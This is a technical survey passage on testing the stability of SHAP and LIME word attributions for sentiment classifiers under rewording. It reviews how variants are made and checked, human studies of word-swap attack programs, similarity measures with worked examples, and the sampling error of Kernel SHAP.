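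*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules from 44 papers. Each rule pairs an edit with its expected effect on a model's output. The collection is a useful source of edits, including swaps of names, pronouns and occupations. Some of the edits in its sentiment rules can keep the label but change how strongly it applies. For example, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark, adding an emphatic adverb, or putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger. A faithful attribution may have to change after such an edit.

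Adding an irrelevant sentence leaves the original words unchanged, so the tester can compare their scores before and after. The added words should score close to zero, and if they don't, the model may be relying on something it should ignore. But it is hard to write a sentence that has no bearing on the label. "I saw it on a Tuesday" is probably safe in a film review, while "I saw it on a plane" may suggest that the film was not worth a ticket. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) had a language model insert distracting words into texts. One of their examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which most readers would no longer call positive.

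### Why deletion and shuffling often do not qualify

Zhang and colleagues also delete random words and shuffle words within a short stretch of text, edits they call destructive. Such edits can show how a system handles incomplete or disordered input, but they often change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the label, and shuffling can turn "not bad, very good" into "not good, very bad". Two of the rules that Cho and colleagues collected reflect this. Under one, the output should change when the keywords are missing, and under the other, the model's confidence should change when the words of a sentence are reordered.

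Deleting words distorts a stability test even if the label stays the same. A program that deletes 20% of the words at random removes the highest-scoring word in about one text in five. Another word must then rank first in the attribution, however good the explainer is.

Deleting or shuffling words is acceptable in special cases. A tester can delete a word that readers agree is redundant, such as the second "very" in "very, very slow". A tester can shuffle the words if the model ignores word order, like the one Crabbé and van der Schaar tested.

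### Checking the variants

The most direct check is to ask people for the label. They should see the variant without the original, so that the original doesn't influence their judgment. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, mixed altered texts with unaltered ones and showed nobody two versions of the same text in this part of the study. The unaltered texts are necessary because readers sometimes disagree with the official label on those too. Several readers should judge each variant. For *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts, and the researchers used the median rating.

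This check establishes that an edit preserves the label, but the meaning may still have changed. Replacing "superb" with "good", for example, weakens the praise but leaves a review positive. To check meaning, people need to see both versions. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether the two are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match. The researchers instead highlighted the differences and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning of the original.

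A check on *entailment* automates part of this work. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The film is long and dull" entails "the film is dull", but the reverse doesn't hold. A check in one direction would therefore miss that the variant has dropped a criticism. Chen and Besenk use a model that estimates the probability $P$ of entailment and take the lower value of the two directions:

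$$M(x, x') = \min\bigl\{P(x \text{ entails } x'),\; P(x' \text{ entails } x)\bigr\}$$

They accept a variant only if $M$ exceeds a threshold. Because this checks meaning, a strict threshold will reject many variants that keep the label, such as "the film is dull" in the example above.

The estimates can be too high. Replacing "superb" with "good" in a sentence about acting scored 0.74, although good acting need not be superb. The "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" scored 0.65. Chen and Besenk report that human annotators judged that a high proportion of the accepted variants kept the label, but these examples suggest that a tester should inspect the scores before choosing a threshold.

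Entailment models also tolerate bad grammar, so Chen and Besenk add a check on fluency. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and they limit the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variant's perplexity to the original's. This value is 0.05 for the "superb" example, a rise in perplexity of about 5%, and 0.25 for the "albeit terrible" example, a rise of about 28%.

Sentence similarity is a quicker but cruder check. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and the tester requires a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors. This shows that the texts are broadly alike, but the label can depend on a single word. For example, TextFooler's similarity check allowed "hardly memorable" to be replaced with "just memorable". The right threshold depends on the encoder. TextFooler uses 0.878. Morris and colleagues used a different encoder and needed 0.98 before people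 agreed on average that the meaning was the same.

The remaining checks concern the model. An edit that leaves the predicted label unchanged is prediction-preserving, but the unchanged label is little evidence that the text has kept its meaning.

A limit on the change in the model's score, such as the one Yin and colleagues use, is stricter. In Sinha and colleagues' film example, a limit of 0.1 would keep only the variant with one swap, because the second swap already lowered the confidence from 0.98 to 0.86. The limit makes large differences between the attributions harder to justify.

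The limit on how much the output may change should use the same scale as the explainer. Some explainers work with log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A change in probability from 0.98 to 0.999 is small, but in log-odds it is a change from about 3.9 to 6.9. A tester who limits the probability but explains the log-odds would let through a large change in the output, and the sum of the SHAP scores would have to change to match it.

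Both Yin and colleagues and Burger and colleagues also limit how many words a program may replace, but this protects the label less than it seems to. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between the number of altered words and whether readers gave the correct label, although texts with more altered words were less clear. Changing one word can reverse a review, as in an example from *TCAB* where an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

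### How often automatic edits change the meaning

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older program, GeneticAttack, on film and business reviews. For each combination of program and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and asked ten people whether each one preserved the meaning of the text. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. The programs also introduced grammatical errors, with "a grates, lanky flick" a typical result. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

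They then made TextFooler stricter by requiring its edits to pass the grammar checker and raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The average ratings on the three datasets rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18, and the share of reviews for which the attack changed the model's prediction fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Much of the models' apparent weakness had come from poor edits. A stability test with loose thresholds could exaggerate the instability of attributions in the same way.

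*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported much better results. People labelled 100 altered film reviews, and their labels agreed with those of the originals 92% of the time. This doesn't contradict the low ratings for meaning, because a review can say something different and still be negative. A similar check in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that people labelled altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Both papers evaluated their own methods, using small samples.

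In a larger independent study, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews, all of at most 50 words. The edits came from nine attack programs. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The difference of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of how often the edits changed the label than the 28% of altered texts that participants mislabelled, because they also mislabelled 11% of the originals.

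The programs varied widely around this average. Hauser and colleagues studied four of the same programs, but had workers rate single word swaps, each shown in a short stretch of text, from 1 to 7 on whether the change preserved the meaning. The table compares the share of texts that kept their label in the first study with the share of swaps rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") in the second.

| Program | Source of substitutes | Correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved (Hauser and colleagues) |
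|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Embedding neighbours | 85.9% | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 7% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 3% |

The two studies used different texts and questions but ranked the programs in the same order. With only two labels, 55.4% is barely better than guessing. BAE had the highest sentence-similarity threshold of the four, at 0.936, so a strict similarity check did not make up for unsuitable substitutes. TextFooler kept the label best, and its figure doesn't differ significantly from that for the originals, but people judged that most of its swaps changed the meaning.

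Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning. If each swap is independently acceptable with probability $p$, a text with $i$ swaps is acceptable with probability $p^i$. For TextFooler, $p$ is 0.24, which gives about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. The estimate counts a text as a failure if even one swap is unacceptable, so it is a poor guide to how often the label changes. Still, it shows how quickly small errors build up when a program edits several words.

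All these studies chose edits that had changed a model's prediction, and an edit that reverses the meaning is more likely to do so. The studies therefore probably overstate the problem for variants that leave the prediction unchanged. None of them measured the size of this bias.

Automatic grammar checks cannot replace readers either. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, but the grammar checker, the same one Morris and colleagues used, found errors in only 17.7%.

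### Are paraphrases by language models better?

Recent language models write far more natural variants than programs that swap words, and the few available counts are encouraging. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) used Claude to paraphrase 250 profiles made up of tweets. GPT-4.1 judged that 244 of the paraphrases kept the meaning in context, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that 230 did. However, both judges were language models, which may miss the same subtleties as Claude.

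*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used three annotators to compare versions of prompts that Claude 3 Opus had reworded. They agreed substantially that the versions described the same task, and the average sentence similarity was 0.93. But a prompt is a plain instruction, so a paraphrase can keep the task without having to preserve irony or the strength of an opinion.

Language models seem to change the emotional tone and length of opinionated text when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays increased positive wording by 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%. Human editors usually changed any category of emotional wording by less than 5%. In *CLEAR* (2025), models that rewrote arguments shortened them by 5% to 37% on average and made them more negative. Revising an essay gives a model more freedom than paraphrasing a sentence,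 so these figures are probably too high for a careful paraphrase. Testers still have good reason to check whether a paraphrase has made a mild complaint harsher.

People still need to check the variants, even when the prompts are careful. *When Distributions Shifts* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase tweets in Yoruba and Igbo, two Nigerian languages, with instructions to preserve sentiment and meaning. The researchers found that it generally did so, but they still had people correct some of the tweets. Chen and Besenk's human check is closer to what a stability test needs, because they asked people about the label and their data include film reviews. But their language model mostly changed or inserted particular words, so the result may not hold for free paraphrases.

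Cho and colleagues tested three language models with 36 of the rules they had collected, and examined by hand 937 cases in which a model's output had broken a rule. About 60% of these cases were real faults in the model. Most of the others came from limitations of such tests on language, which the researchers expect to remain even if a language model makes the edits. A tester who finds a large change in an attribution should therefore reread the variant for a bad edit before looking for a fault in the explainer.

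### One review, three methods

Suppose a sentiment model gives this review a 0.96 probability of being positive: "There is hardly a dull moment in this comedy, and Anna Berg is terrific." The tester allows the probability to change by at most 0.05 and produces five variants with three methods. The review, the probabilities and the readers' answers are all invented.

| Method | Variant | Readers' label | Probability of "positive" |
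|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | There is hardly a **boring** moment in this comedy, and Anna Berg is terrific. | Positive | 0.95 |
| WordNet | There is hardly a dull moment in this comedy, and Anna Berg is **terrifying**. | Divided | 0.92 |
| Masked language model | There is **often** a dull moment in this comedy, and Anna Berg is terrific. | Divided | 0.93 |
| Large language model | This comedy almost never drags, and Anna Berg is superb. | Positive | 0.97 |
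| Large language model | This comedy rarely drags, and Anna Berg does a decent job. | Positive | 0.84 |

The tester accepts "boring" as a replacement for "dull" because the two words mean much the same here. The tester rejects "terrifying" as a replacement for "terrific" because, although "terrific" once had that meaning, "terrifying" may well be a criticism in a comedy. Replacing "hardly" with "often" leaves the sentence grammatical, but the tester rejects this edit too because it removes a negation and turns praise into a complaint.

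The model's output would not have exposed either mistake, because the model still predicts "positive" for both variants and both probabilities are within the limit. If "hardly" had a large positive score in the original, a faithful attribution would probably give "often" a very different score. Without the readers' answers, the tester might have counted that difference as a failure of the explainer.

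Both of the large language model's paraphrases keep the label, but only the one with "superb" also stays within the limit. "A decent job" is much weaker praise than "terrific", and the probability falls by 0.12. A strict entailment check should reject this variant as well. The tester could still use it in a test that requires only the same label, but should expect the scores to change more.

### How discarding variants biases the sample

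A tester who requires the same predicted label discards every variant on which the prediction changes. The remaining variants come disproportionately from texts that the model classified with high probability, because a small change can move a probability of 0.55 across the decision boundary but rarely one of 0.98. A limit on the change in score removes more variants, and tends to remove the heavier rewordings, as it did in the film example. Attributions may well be more stable on the remaining variants than on harmless rewordings in general.

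The effect can distort a comparison between models. Suppose we write 100 label-preserving variants, and model A keeps its prediction on 90 of them while model B keeps it on 60. If the attributions are stable for 81 of A's 90 and 54 of B's 60, both models have a stability rate of 90%. But a user who rewords a text has an 81% chance of getting the same prediction with a stable attribution from A, and only a 54% chance from B. The two 90% rates also describe different sets of texts, so a fairer comparison of the attributions would use only the variants on which both models kept their predictions.

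Some variants that change a model's prediction should be discarded because they also change the correct label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people swapped words by hand to change a classifier's prediction while trying to keep the sentiment. When they succeeded in changing the prediction, other people judged that only 58% of the edited texts still had the intended sentiment. For the remaining 42%, the new prediction may have been correct. A tester who discards variants with changed predictions before asking readers to check the labels can't tell these bad edits from the model's mistakes.

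It is therefore better to collect the readers' labels first, at least for a random sample if there are too many variants to check. The tester can then report how many label-preserving variants changed the prediction and how stable the attributions were on the rest. Zhang and colleagues give results for all their variants and for only those with an unchanged prediction, so a reader can see how much the filter changed the result.

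## Matching words and measuring how far two attributions differ

The reversal of "tedious film" showed why a tester should match scores by word before comparing them. Matching is also necessary when an edit adds or removes a word. Suppose an explainer gives the words of "the film is dull" the scores (0, 0.1, 0, 0.9) and those of "honestly, the film is dull" the scores (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.9). Every shared word keeps its score and "honestly" scores zero, so the attribution is very stable. But comparing the lists position by position pairs the 0.9 for "dull" in the first with the 0 for "is" in the second, and the cosine similarity is 0. If the tester matches the words and enters a zero for "honestly" in the first list, the similarity is 1.

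### From subwords to words

Matching by word requires one score per word, but classifiers break less common words into fragments called subwords, and many explainers score each subword separately. *Inseq* (2023), which introduces a toolkit for feature attribution, gives the example of "Explanation", which a model may receive as "Expl" and "anation". It calls merging subword scores a "fundamental but often overlooked step".

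For SHAP, the natural method is to add the scores of a word's subwords, because the word scores then still add up to the change in the model's output. *DePass* (2025), which presents another explainer with additive scores, notes that a word's score may be spread over its subwords, such as "Catal" and "onia". *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the average instead, so that a word's importance won't depend on how the model splits it. For additive scores, however, averaging can make importance depend on the split. If "tedious" stays whole and scores −0.6, and "exasperating" is split into three subwords that score −0.2 each, both words total −0.6, but the average for "exasperating" is only −0.2.

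Even a word's total score depends somewhat on how the model splits the word. Suppose a classifier's probability of "negative" rises by 0.6 when the text is complete, and doesn't rise at all if any part is missing. In "truly tedious", the two words share the 0.6 equally, so each has a SHAP score of 0.3. If the variant is "truly exasperating" and the model splits "exasperating" in two, each of the three parts scores 0.2. "Exasperating" then has a total of 0.4, and "truly" has dropped from 0.3 to 0.2, although the model's output for every combination of whole words is the same as before.

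*Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) describes a way to check whether attribution scores add up. The check scores each correction to a sentence, then groups the corrections whose scores have the same sign and scores each group as a single unit. If two corrections score 0.2 and 0.1, their group should score about 0.3. A tester could run the same check on the subwords of a word.

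Having the explainer hide whole words from the start is safer, and it also avoids giving the model texts with half a word missing. Some evidence from speech classifiers supports this. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that explainers that alter the input gave much more reliable word scores when they altered whole words than when the researchers combined scores for smaller pieces of the recording.

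### Synonyms and free paraphrases

Synonym swaps are easy to match because the program that makes the edit can record which word replaced which. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses this record to match each word in the original attribution to itself or its replacement in the variant's attribution. If neither appears there, the word is left unmatched.

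When a word is repeated, LIME removes all its occurrences together and gives them a single score. In one case from Burger and colleagues' 2023 study of LIME, the study's program replaced "think" with "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking". The word rose from fifth place to first, but its score now covered two occurrences, so the scores before and after the change aren't comparable. A tester can avoid this by rejecting any replacement that already occurs in the text.

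Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, developed a method for variants that share almost no words with the original. They gave multilingual models English texts and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French translations, and the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An automatic word aligner matched the words of each English text with those of its translation. Zaman and Belinkov then added up the scores of all the foreign words matched to each English word. For example, they compared the score of "8pm" with the total for the German "20" and "Uhr". They calculated the Spearman correlation between the English scores and these totals.

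The same steps should work for a paraphrase in one language if the tester corrects two problems with Zaman and Belinkov's formula. It counts a foreign word twice if the word is matched to two English words, and it drops the score of a foreign word without a match. The tester can avoid double counting by comparing groups of words. For example, the tester can compare the total for "almost never drags" in "This comedy almost never drags" with the total for "hardly a dull moment" in "There is hardly a dull moment in this comedy", since no single word in the first sentence corresponds to "dull". Larger groups make the test less sensitive, because scores can shift between words in a group without changing the total. The tester should keep the groups small and choose them before looking at the scores.

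The tester should keep unmatched words in the comparison and give each a zero in the list where it is missing. If the tester dropped an unmatched word such as "honestly", an attribution that shifted most of its weight to that word could still look stable.

Gradient methods produce a score for every number in the vector that represents a word, so these scores must first be combined into one. Zaman and Belinkov tried two ways of doing this: taking the average, and taking the square root of the sum of squares. For an explainer that multiplies the gradient by the input, the correlation between languages was 0.06 with the average and 0.72 with the square root. The square root method discards the signs, so some of the agreement may come from missing cases where a word switched from supporting a prediction to opposing it.

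### Five measures

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the scores in the original and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ the scores of the matching words in the variant. *Cosine similarity* treats the two lists as vectors and measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and large scores have far more influence on it than small ones.

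The *Spearman correlation* compares only the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two attributions rank the words in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The shortcut formula based on squared rank differences is exact only without ties, and attributions often contain several zeros, which are tied. In that case the tester should give tied words their average rank and calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks.

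*Top-k overlap* compares the sets $A_k$ and $B_k$ of the $k$ highest-ranked words. It is usually the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

The *top-1 flip rate* is the share of $N$ pairs of texts in which the top word changes. If $t(x)$ is the top word of text $x$, and $x'_j$ is the variant of $x_j$,

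$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[t(x_j) \neq t(x'_j)\bigr]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a change and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues settle ties by taking the leftmost word. The formula they print identifies the top word by its position. Read literally, it would count a flip whenever an edit deleted an earlier word, even if the same word stayed on top. The comparison should use matched words.

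*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) compares the top word of one list with the top word of the other, then the top two with the top two, and so on. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give this version for lists of $n$ words:

$$\text{RBO} = \frac{|A_n \cap B_n|}{n}\,p^n + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p^i\,\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{i}$$

The tester chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. The comparison of the two top words has a weight of $1-p$ in the result, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.1 at $p = 0.9$. The term before the sum corrects for the limited length of the lists. The formula in the 2025 paper by Burger and colleagues omits this term, so two identical five-word lists would score only 0.41 at $p = 0.9$.

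| Measure | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The overall size of the scores, and most changes in small scores |
| Spearman correlation | How far apart the scores are |
| Top-k overlap | The order within the top k, and everything below it |
| Top-1 flip rate | Every word except the top one, and how narrowly it leads |
| Rank-biased overlap | How far apart the scores are |

The last four measures also depend on whether the tester ranks words by score or by absolute score. Ranking by score puts a word that strongly opposes the prediction last. With ranking by absolute score, a word that goes from −0.6 to 0.6 keeps its rank although its role has reversed. A tester who wants to include opposing words should rank by absolute score and count sign changes separately.

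### One pair of attributions, several verdicts

Suppose a classifier labels "Funny, warm, clever little film" as positive, and still does when we replace "funny" with "amusing".

| Word | Original score | Variant score | Original rank | Variant rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny / amusing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| warm | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| clever | 0.18 | 0.31 | 3 | 1 |
| little | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
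| film | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

The products of the paired scores add up to 0.228, and the two vectors have lengths 0.570 and 0.445, so the cosine similarity is 0.228 / (0.570 × 0.445) = 0.90. The rank differences are −1, −1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Both lists have the same top three words, so the top-3 overlap is 1. But the top word has changed from "funny" to "clever", so this pair counts as a flip.

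A tester could therefore describe the attribution as nearly unchanged or say that the main reason for the prediction is different. The first description leaves out that the word's score fell by 0.20 when "funny" became "amusing" and that the score for "clever" rose by 0.13. The top-3 overlap does not reflect either change. The second leaves out that "clever" leads by only 0.01 in the variant, so a second run of the explainer might well put "amusing" back on top. RBO can support either description, since it is 0.375 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.855 at $p = 0.9$.

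The cosine of 0.90 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because all the scores are positive. If we shuffled the variant's scores at random among the five words, the cosine would still average 0.58. The top-3 overlap would average 0.46, because any two sets of three words chosen from five share at least one word. Only the Spearman correlation would average zero. Before calling a result high, a tester should calculate the value that shuffled scores would give, especially for short texts.

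Spearman correlation has the opposite weakness. Suppose four words score (0.80, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) in the original and (0.80, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) in the variant. The first word has nearly all of the attribution in both, and the cosine similarity is above 0.99. But the Spearman correlation is only 0.20, because two negligible words have swapped ranks.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) conclude that Spearman correlation is better than cosine similarity at separating good explanations from bad ones. They asked language models multiple-choice questions and had them write five explanations of each answer. They then computed how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation, and compared the answer's attribution with each explanation's. With one model and one set of questions, the least similar of the five explanations averaged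 0.05 by Spearman and the most similar averaged 0.32. By cosine, the averages were 0.08 and 0.09.

The wider spread is useful if it reflects real differences between the explanations, but the four-word example shows that it can also be noise from words that hardly matter. Admoni and colleagues' example is a question about sailing, for which the explanation with the higher correlation was that wind fills the sails, which is correct. One well-chosen example can't show how much of the spread is noise. They also compare two attributions over the same words, so they don't test how either measure behaves when the input is reworded.

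### Choosing a measure and a threshold in advance

The best measure depends on how people will use the attribution. If a screen highlights one word, the flip rate measures the change a user would notice, and if it highlights three, top-3 overlap does. If people read the scores as amounts, the tester needs both cosine similarity and the largest change in any single score, because halving every score leaves cosine similarity unchanged. RBO suits people who read down a ranked list and gradually lose interest. Burger and colleagues (2023) chose its parameter $p$ so that 90% of the weight fell on the top five words of a film review, and 95% on the top two words of a tweet.

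Two measures can show different amounts of change in the same attributions, so it helps to report both. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the attributions of an explainer called RISE had an average rank stability of 0.69 under paraphrase and a top-5 overlap of 0.86. The top five parts of the input mostly stayed the same, while the order changed more.

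The studies by Burger and colleagues show that the similarity score can depend heavily on the choice of measure. In one description of a patient's symptoms, their program replaced "vomit" with "puked" and "lot" with "lots". The similarity between the LIME attributions for the original and altered texts ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across the nine measures they used.

Burger, Walter and Le then ran a worst-case search with each of the nine measures. A search succeeded if it found a variant whose attribution was less similar to the original's than a set threshold. On tweets averaging 11 words, with a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded 88% of the time with the Jaccard index, 40% with RBO at $p = 0.5$, and 7% with RBO at $p = 0.9$. Lowering the threshold to 30% reduced the success rate with the Jaccard index to 2%. Someone who chose the measure and threshold after seeing these results could call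 LIME either very stable or very unstable.

The search almost always succeeded with a measure they call Kendall's tau, and they conclude that the measure is far too sensitive. That conclusion doesn't apply to the usual Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of words that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings. Their formula counts the positions where the two rankings have different words. If the last word moves to the top, every other word drops one place and the similarity falls to zero, which is much the same mistake as comparing "the film is dull" by position. Their "Spearman" measure also differs from the correlation above, since it adds up how many places each word has moved.

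Much of the Jaccard index's sensitivity came from treating a replaced word as missing. In the 2025 paper, Burger and colleagues gave synonyms partial credit based on how similar their embeddings were. At the 50% threshold, this cut the success rate with the Jaccard index from 88% to zero on the tweets, and from 98% to 8% on the descriptions of symptoms. The success rate with RBO at $p = 0.5$ did not change. They rescored variants that the search had found using the original measures, so a search aimed at the new measures might succeed more often. Embedding similarity is also a doubtful basis for partial credit because it can be high for antonyms. If readers have already confirmed that a synonym keeps the label, it is simpler to treat the two words as a full match.

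If the threshold falls within the variation between repeat runs, calculated with the same measure, unedited texts will fail the test. Burger, Walter and Le used thresholds of 30% to 60% because LIME's own randomness can lower similarity to about 70% on some datasets. The threshold should also correspond to a change that matters to the user, since a highly repeatable explainer may show clear differences that are too small to affect anyone's decision.

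Some measures can take only a few values. Top-3 overlap can be 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0, so minimums of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same effect. A tester who wants to tolerate one changed word out of three has to set the minimum at 0.5 or lower.

None of these measures accounts for how much editing was needed. In another of Burger, Walter and Le's examples, a program replaced four words of a tweet about dogs and tennis, and the similarity fell to 26.5%. Replacing only "play" with "toy" in "play tennis" lowered it to 28.9%. A drop this large would be more worrying after one harmless edit than after four, although readers should reject "toy tennis" before it enters the test. It therefore helps to report the number of edits beside the similarity.

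### The Explanation Stability Score

Sakib and colleagues use cosine similarity for a different comparison. Their Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the average similarity between the SHAP attributions of *different* texts with the same label. If $P$ is the set of such pairs, and $\phi(x)$ is the list of SHAP scores for text $x$, then

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P} \cos\bigl(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\bigr)$$

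The aim is to find out whether a model relies on similar evidence across a whole class, and to expose reliance on features it should not use. This is reasonable because a test that compares each review only with its own variants can't show whether the model treats all positive reviews similarly.

They calculated the score for three language models from 2018 and 2019, trained to classify the SST-2 film-review sentences. They then replaced words with WordNet synonyms, with a 20% chance for each replacement, and calculated the score again. These are the results on the test data.

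| Model | ESS, original texts | ESS, after synonym edits | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | −14% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | −10% |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | −23% |

For BERT, Sakib and colleagues report that the fall is statistically significant (p = 0.021) and take it as evidence that paraphrasing makes explanations less stable. But the fall means only that the edited reviews' attributions resembled one another slightly less than the original reviews' attributions did, because neither column compares a review with its own variant.

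The ESS can stay the same while every attribution changes. Suppose two reviews, each two words long, both have the scores (1, 0) before the edits and (0, 1) after. The ESS is 1 both times, but in each review all the credit has moved from one word to the other.

It can also fall when nothing important has changed. Sakib and colleagues describe no step that matches words between texts, and it is hard to see how such a step would match "a warm, funny film" with "the acting is superb". If the comparison goes by position, it pairs "warm" with "acting". A synonym that splits into more subwords than the original word would then shift every later score by one or more places, as "honestly" did. This could explain some of the fall, but the published averages don't show how much.

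The p-value also needs caution because each review belongs to many pairs, so the similarities are not independent. A t-test that assumed independence would overstate the evidence. Even if the fall is real, it is only 0.015 on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

The results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, show how hard the score is to interpret. Sakib and colleagues conclude that its explanations were the least consistent but also more robust to paraphrasing. Its score fell by only 0.0014, but the score was already very low, and the drop was the largest of the three models relative to the starting score.

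A paired version would compare each text $x_i$ with its own variant $x'_i$:

$$\text{Paired score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\bigl(\phi(x_i), \tilde\phi(x'_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde\phi(x'_i)$ is the variant's attribution after the tester has added up the subword scores and matched the words to those of the original. The tester would calculate the same average between two runs on the unchanged texts. If that average were 0.97 and the average for the variants were 0.90, rewording would have lowered the similarity by 0.07 more than repeating the run did. Each text would supply one difference between the two similarities, averaged over its variants, so a paired test could treat the texts as independent.

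Answering the question about a whole class requires comparing scores by word rather than by position. *TopEx* (2023) combines subword Shapley values into word scores, then combines their absolute values across many texts to give each word in the vocabulary one score. It can also remove the effect of word frequency. A tester could build one list of these scores from the original positive reviews and another from their variants, then match synonyms across the two lists before comparing scores. The absolute values would again hide changes of sign, so words that support the label and words that oppose it should have separate lists.

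A model with a crude shortcut might get a high value on such a comparison because it relies on the same word in every input. The newsgroup classifier that used "Posting" to identify atheism, for example, could have had very consistent attributions across that class. A model that interpreted film reviews correctly would rely on "superb" in one and "hilarious" in another, which could lower the value.

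## How SHAP and LIME react to small changes and to chance

An attribution can change after a rewording even if the model treats both texts alike, because the explainer adds variation of its own. In SHAP and LIME, this variation has four sources. The explainer tests only a random sample of word subsets, replaces the missing words with a filler, divides the text into units, and relies on the model's outputs for masked texts unlike any in the training data. Running the explainer twice on the same text reveals only part of this variation.

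| Source | Two runs on the same text | A text and its variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of word subsets | Scores differ | Scores differ |
| Filler for missing words | Scores differ only if the explainer picks the filler at random | Scores can differ, because the filler may suit one text better |
| Units | No difference | Scores can differ if a synonym splits into more pieces |
| Unfamiliar masked texts | No difference | Scores can differ, because the model may respond erratically |

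### Sampling error in Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any model. Like LIME, but with different weights, it fits an additive formula to the model's outputs on random subsets of the words. For a text of $n$ words, it looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

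The large brackets contain the error of the additive formula on the subset $S$, and $\pi(S)$ is its weight. In a ten-word text, a subset of one word or nine words has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a subset of five. With these weights, fitting the formula to every possible subset gives exactly the Shapley values.

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text. Sarpong and Commey explain that it treats these two as fixed conditions, so the scores add up correctly even when individual scores are wrong. If chance makes one word's score 0.05 too high, the other scores must be 0.05 too low in total.

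Evaluating every subset would take too many model calls, so the program uses a random sample, which introduces sampling error. If a quantity has variance $s^2$ from one random subset to the next, its average over $m$ independent subsets has variance $s^2/m$ and standard error $s/\sqrt{m}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many model calls.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examined whether Kernel SHAP follows this rule. Its error is hard to analyse because it uses the same sample to estimate both how often words occur together in the subsets and how the model's output depends on them. They built a modified version that calculates exactly how often words occur together, and proved that the variance of its scores falls in proportion to $1/m$. For the original method they had only experimental evidence, in which the variance multiplied by the number of samples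 stayed constant, as the rule predicts. The original was also much more accurate than the modified version for the same number of samples, and its systematic error was negligible.

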